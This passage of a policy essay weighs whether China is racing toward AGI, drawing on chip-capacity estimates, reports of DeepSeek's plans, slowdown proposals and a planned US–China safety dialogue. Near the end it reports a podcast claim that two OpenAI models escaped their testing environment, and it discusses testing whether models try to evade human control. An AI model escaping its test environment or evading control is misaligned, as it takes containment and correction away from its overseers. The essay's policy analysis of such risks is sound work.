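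The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further in a working paper for the Hoover Institution. He sees two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints. Ferguson could be right even if Beijing has no interest in AGI, since two countries can be in an arms race without pursuing the same goal if each builds because the other is building. Speed also matters in cybersecurity, whatever either government thinks about AGI. Chan himself warned that America would be in a bad position if China were first to have a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding security flaws, and tested it on American defences.

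But the race claim common in Washington depends on both rivalry and a lasting prize for whoever reaches AGI first. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the idea of such a prize. Neither Edelman nor Ferguson shows that China's leaders are pursuing one.

### The Chinese companies that want AGI

Some Chinese companies are trying to build advanced AI, or say they are. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names DeepSeek and Alibaba. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of making money, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026). Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, reported that he had stressed this goal to investors repeatedly.

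A much fuller account appeared in July 2026, when people began sharing what they said was a transcript of Liang's 20 May meeting with investors. The Chinese business site Huxiu published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), "Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting", and warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Software had transcribed the recording and AI had tidied the text, without marking who was speaking. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the remarks spread, DeepSeek told potential investors it was suspending its next funding round.

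The transcript describes a route to AGI in stages. DeepSeek has already built models that reason step by step and is now working on agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Next comes continual learning, which would let a model build on its experience as a person does. Models would then start to improve themselves, and robots would come last. This is close to the future Aschenbrenner describes, in which AI takes over AI research. If the transcript is genuine, at least one leading Chinese laboratory has much the same goal as its American rivals.

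Whether the Chinese state shares that aim is less clear. In May 2026 the state-backed China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund was due to be a lead investor in DeepSeek, TMTPost reported. The fund was set up to build China's chip industry, so it has good reason to back a large customer for Chinese chips, whatever its view of AGI. Its money would still help pay for AGI research. ChinaTalk wrote in *The DeepSeek Thesis* that whether the company can pursue its long-term ambitions "might not be up to them".

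Belief in a race can also spread through Chinese companies without any order from Beijing. Wang Peng, an expert at Tencent's research institute, complained in *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start* that once storytellers have set a direction, everyone else can only compete to run faster along it.

### Different aims or too few chips?

China might also look restrained because it lacks the chips to race. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimates the gap by studying a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

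They estimated that Horinger has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The equivalent of 81,000 chips is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

China as a whole is in a similar position. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each worth about 0.76 of an H100. Together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or about three-fifths of Colossus 2 alone. This excludes Huawei's older chips and any that Chinese companies have obtained from Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Both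 studies attribute the gap to American export controls.

Chinese companies would use more chips if they could get them. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. The Taiwanese site yam News quoted the remarks attributed to Liang in *DeepSeek押注AGI路線 創辦人梁文峰：克制本身就是戰略* (2026). According to these remarks, DeepSeek believed that bigger models were better and was short of computing power rather than will. Its well-known efficiency was described as a response to constraints rather than a matter of principle.

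That weakens one part of Chan's argument. If Liang was speaking for other developers too, the efficiency race is largely a way of coping with the chip shortage. Chan allows for this. His essay attributes China's approach to industry constraints as well as Beijing's priorities, and he said on the podcast that export controls were slowing Chinese laboratories. Money also limits Chinese developers. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone.

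The shortage doesn't explain everything. Xi adopted his broad list of technologies before the American chip controls of October 2022, so they weren't the reason for it. The shortage doesn't explain AI Plus either, because running AI in factories, hospitals and offices takes a great deal of computing power. A government that cared most about reaching AGI first would be tempted to save its chips for training the most advanced models, but Beijing is encouraging the whole economy to use AI. The two uses may not compete for every chip, though, because Chan thinks Huawei's chips may be good enough to run models even where they are poor for training them.

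How China divides its chips is therefore better evidence of its aims than how many it has. According to the transcript, DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips in May 2026. If that is right, Horinger alone has about four times as much as the best-known Chinese company trying to build AGI. Cottier and Bye think the site probably serves many users. So the government doesn't seem to be gathering its scarce chips for one attempt at AGI, although some of DeepSeek's rivals may have more computing power than it does, and satellite images can't show what anyone is training.

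Beijing could still change its mind, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it would be limited to the chips it could get, and Epoch AI doesn't expect those to be plentiful soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

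## Does Greer's account favour a slowdown or a race?

If Beijing is not saving its scarce chips for one attempt at AGI, some Americans will conclude that China would agree to slow down, and others that America can win outright if it hurries. Greer discusses neither a slowdown nor a sprint to AGI in his 2024 essay or his 2026 speech, so any conclusion about them drawn from his account is an inference. He came closest at the end of the speech, when he left the technologists to answer whether it matters if the Chinese pioneer the century's greatest technologies.

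### What a deal would ask of Beijing

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for an agreed slowdown. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

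Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the plan with five others, told Axios' *First look* that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. Under the plan, companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly and without racing each other in secret. They would let outsiders check their work by disclosing everything except their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

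Life would still change greatly under the proposal, which Semafor described as a temporary pause in frontier research. By the mid-2030s, only 8% of Americans would have paid work, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) to a long interview with Kokotajlo. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast. The deal would ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems improve themselves too quickly for people to keep up.

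An earlier draft treaty shows how governments might enforce such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. The coalition would measure scale in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, and track AI chips to check compliance. Existing safe applications would stay available.

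On Greer's account, Beijing could accept a limit on the largest training runs while giving up fairly little. A government that wants better batteries, reactors and crops, and AI in its factories, could still pursue nearly all of that, whereas one that had staked everything on reaching AGI first would be giving up its main goal.

China's chip shortage means it would give up even less by agreeing to a slowdown. Chan told Congress that if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI, America would hold "the decisive advantage". A limit on training would therefore restrain America where it is strongest and leave China free to compete in other areas. Greer also thinks China's plan would work best in years of peace, which is another reason to favour a deal. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could let one country disarm another, an uncontrolled race would put that peace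 at risk.

### Why Beijing might refuse

A government with little interest in AGI also has little reason to sign a treaty against it. The case for a slowdown depends on both governments believing that superintelligence is possible, fairly near and dangerous to everyone. If China's leaders think of AI as something more like electricity, they will see an American proposal to cap it as another form of chip controls. Greer's evidence therefore suggests that Beijing would give up less by agreeing to a slowdown, but also that it would see less benefit in one.

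Accidents could change this. In the CFR podcast episode *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, host Sebastian Mallaby said OpenAI had admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment. Chinese leaders could worry about such escapes even if they don't want AGI, especially if the next one begins in a Chinese laboratory.

In the 2026 speech Greer also said that Xi's countrymen need only look at their own history, a reference to the Qing dynasty, to see the "viciousness" that awaits those who fall too far behind. When offered any deal, leaders who believe this will ask whether it would keep China permanently in second place.

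The answer depends on how the limit works. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American training run uses ten times as much computing power as the largest Chinese one. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve that lead for as long as the deal lasts, while a shared ceiling at the current American level would let China catch up. Xi could present the ceiling at home as a success, but he would have great difficulty defending the freeze. American negotiators would find the ceiling harder to defend, because it would give away their lead. Greer's account suggests that agreeing on the type of limit would be the hardest part of the bargain, perhaps harder than persuading Beijing to talk at all.

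The sudden breakout that Aschenbrenner feared is a problem for Beijing as well as Washington. The side with more chips can break out faster, and America currently has more. If a deal left those chips in American data centres and only restricted their use, China would have to worry that a later president might switch them back to training.

One idea in the AI Futures plan seems to address this. The show notes for *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a possible deal, summarise it as "mutually assured deniability of compute", which suggests that each side could cut off the other's computing power if the other cheated. The notes also list Amodo Design's device for verifying how chips are used as the closest existing technology to what one auditing scheme would need, implying that the full technology doesn't exist yet. Both governments would also have to admit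 inspectors or monitoring equipment to some of their most sensitive buildings. That would be especially awkward for the Chinese Communist Party, which tells its history as a story of foreign bullying.

Beijing would have another reason to hesitate if AI speeds up work in materials, genetics and energy, as McCarter expects, because a cap on the most capable models would also slow the rest of Xi's list. Greer and Yu allowed in 2024 that if forecasts of AI's explosive growth were "remotely accurate", technology might give China the new source of growth it needs. Xi would want to know how much of that growth he would lose under the cap. Kokotajlo's group can reply that growth would stay very high under its plan, but that is only part of a scenario, and Chinese planners would be right to ask for better evidence.

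Beijing could still agree to a deal. Greer's account makes one easier to imagine than if China were racing to build AGI, but it gives no sign that Chinese leaders want one now.

### "If we slow down, China won't"

The usual American argument for racing is that if America slows down, China won't, and authoritarian AI will win, so America has to run as fast as it can. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, described this reasoning and called it "complete BS" on CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

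Greer's account doesn't support such a flat dismissal. The leaders he describes have organised the state around making the next technological leap first, and they would probably not give up an important technology because America had paused. The documents Greer reads offer little reason to expect that a unilateral American pause would inspire a Chinese one.

But a country can refuse to pause without being close to winning. Whether an American delay would hand China the lead depends on how long it lasted and how fast Chinese laboratories, which are short of chips, could move in the meantime. A delay of a few months would be far less risky than one of ten years. The risk also depends on how China would catch up. If the main danger is the theft that Aschenbrenner feared, better security would protect the lead more reliably than greater speed, because a faster laboratory with bad security mostly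 produces more to steal.

Some people want America to stay ahead so that China will cooperate. *America is still beating China*, a Noahpinion essay, accepts that both countries have an interest in strict safeguards and perhaps even in regulating the pace of development. It argues that the Party seeks power and would be much more likely to cooperate if American AI were "comfortably ahead". That is plausible, since a government that expected to win would have little reason to stop. But on Greer's reading, a large American lead would also make China more afraid of being locked into second place. The lead would help only if America were willing to give up some of it in a deal, and the people most eager to build it are often the least willing to do that.

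### Sprinting or rebuilding

Suppose America does decide that it has to compete. Greer's account raises the question of what it should compete in.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin summed up the prevailing strategy as "maximum acceleration, paired with maximum denial of chips and technology". That strategy makes sense if the contest is over AGI. If Greer is right about China's aims, America could reach AGI first and still trail China in batteries, nuclear construction and factory automation.

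The answer then depends on what superintelligence could do. If it brought the sudden leap in research that Situational Awareness predicts, China's many scientists would soon matter little, and America would have been right to bet on AI. A reader made a milder version of this argument in a comment on Greer's speech, writing that Claude Code or its successor might soon outperform any team of scientists, and that specialised technical training would then be "a depreciating asset".

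The argument is weakest at the step from discovery to production. An automated scientist might quickly design a better reactor, but someone would still have to pour the concrete, train the operators and make the valves. China is good at this work, and America is out of practice. Very capable robots might eventually do it, but Chan expects China to advance faster in robotics too. So even people who expect superintelligence soon have a reason to care about the industries on Xi's list, unless they think it will arrive so suddenly that nothing built beforehand will matter.

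Those who doubt that it is coming soon have an even stronger reason. In his *Testimony to the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, Robert Atkinson (2026) said that the old belief that China could not innovate had proved false, and called for "bold reforms in the U.S. research system". Atkinson works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours government support for technology. Greer's evidence supports the same conclusion, although he does not recommend a policy.

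Between a sixth and a fifth of America's science and engineering graduates are Chinese, Greer told the technologists, and many go home for the pay and the research opportunities. Many Chinese laboratories have 30 or 40 people, about as many as a commercial laboratory in America. Greer cited a study which found that returning scientists became lead authors on 2.5 times as many papers as colleagues who stayed in the United States. The study looked at a Chinese programme for recruiting talented young researchers, who were probably better funded than most people who return. Even so, if America wants to keep such people, money for laboratories and secure visas would help more than a larger data centre.

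America could in principle pursue AI and revive its science at the same time. Most of the money for the AI build-out comes from private companies, which would not redirect it to university science if they stopped building, so a slowdown in AI would not by itself fund a scientific revival. The two efforts do compete for some things, such as electricity, skilled researchers and political attention. Political attention may be the scarcest of these. If Congress believes AGI will settle the contest within three years, it has little reason to fund six-year doctoral programmes.

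### What the two governments are actually discussing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and afterwards their governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. The dialogue had not begun by 23 July, when Sheehan (2026) proposed an agenda for it in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

Sheehan takes the race idea more seriously than his remarks to Transformer might suggest. He writes that both powers see AI as critical to the contest for supremacy, and that this is driving an "accelerating race" to build the most powerful systems. He thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now. Instead he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security.

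The two sides would share warnings about new threats and methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, and experts would discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. Sheehan admits that sharing tests is delicate, because learning to test for an ability can be close to learning to build it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, America should probably want even its adversaries to use it.

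China would also have something to teach about regulating AI. Over the past four years it has issued what Sheehan calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, which include compulsory registration and testing of models. He thinks they did not slow innovation dramatically. The earliest rules were meant to keep AI from disrupting the Party's control of information, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears superintelligence. But they do show that it will restrain its own companies when it thinks control is at stake.

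This modest plan suits the government Greer describes better than a treaty would. It would not require Beijing to accept a ceiling or foreign inspectors, and leaders who are relying on technology to rescue the economy have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. Xi has already said that AI must stay under human control. According to The Cognitive Revolution's show notes, Sheehan makes the point that a speech by Xi gives everyone below him "something to cite". Greer also thinks the Party works this way. A Chinese official who wants stricter testing can therefore now quote Xi.

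The plan's weakness is that it does nothing to slow AI development. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as in the AI Futures scenario, both governments might learn from shared testing methods that they were in danger without gaining a way to stop. Sheehan concedes that his approach might not be enough and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly.

Greer also says America should walk away if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in return for looser export controls on chips, because half-hearted safety work doesn't succeed. This is persuasive about safety research, which depends on people wanting to find the faults in their own models, but less so about a limit on computing power. If inspectors could reliably count chips and measure training runs, a reluctant government could comply as fully as an eager one. Access to chips is also one of the few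 things America could offer that Beijing plainly wants, so a later negotiation over the pace of AI development would probably have to consider it again.

The dialogue could also supply evidence that Party documents can't. Sheehan observes that an official's claim to take a risk "very seriously" is weak evidence by itself, but a long technical conversation often shows whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. American officials could ask their counterparts how they test whether a model is trying to escape human control, and what they would do if a model failed the test. Detailed answers would suggest that some people in the Chinese government already regard advanced AI as more than another item on Xi's list.
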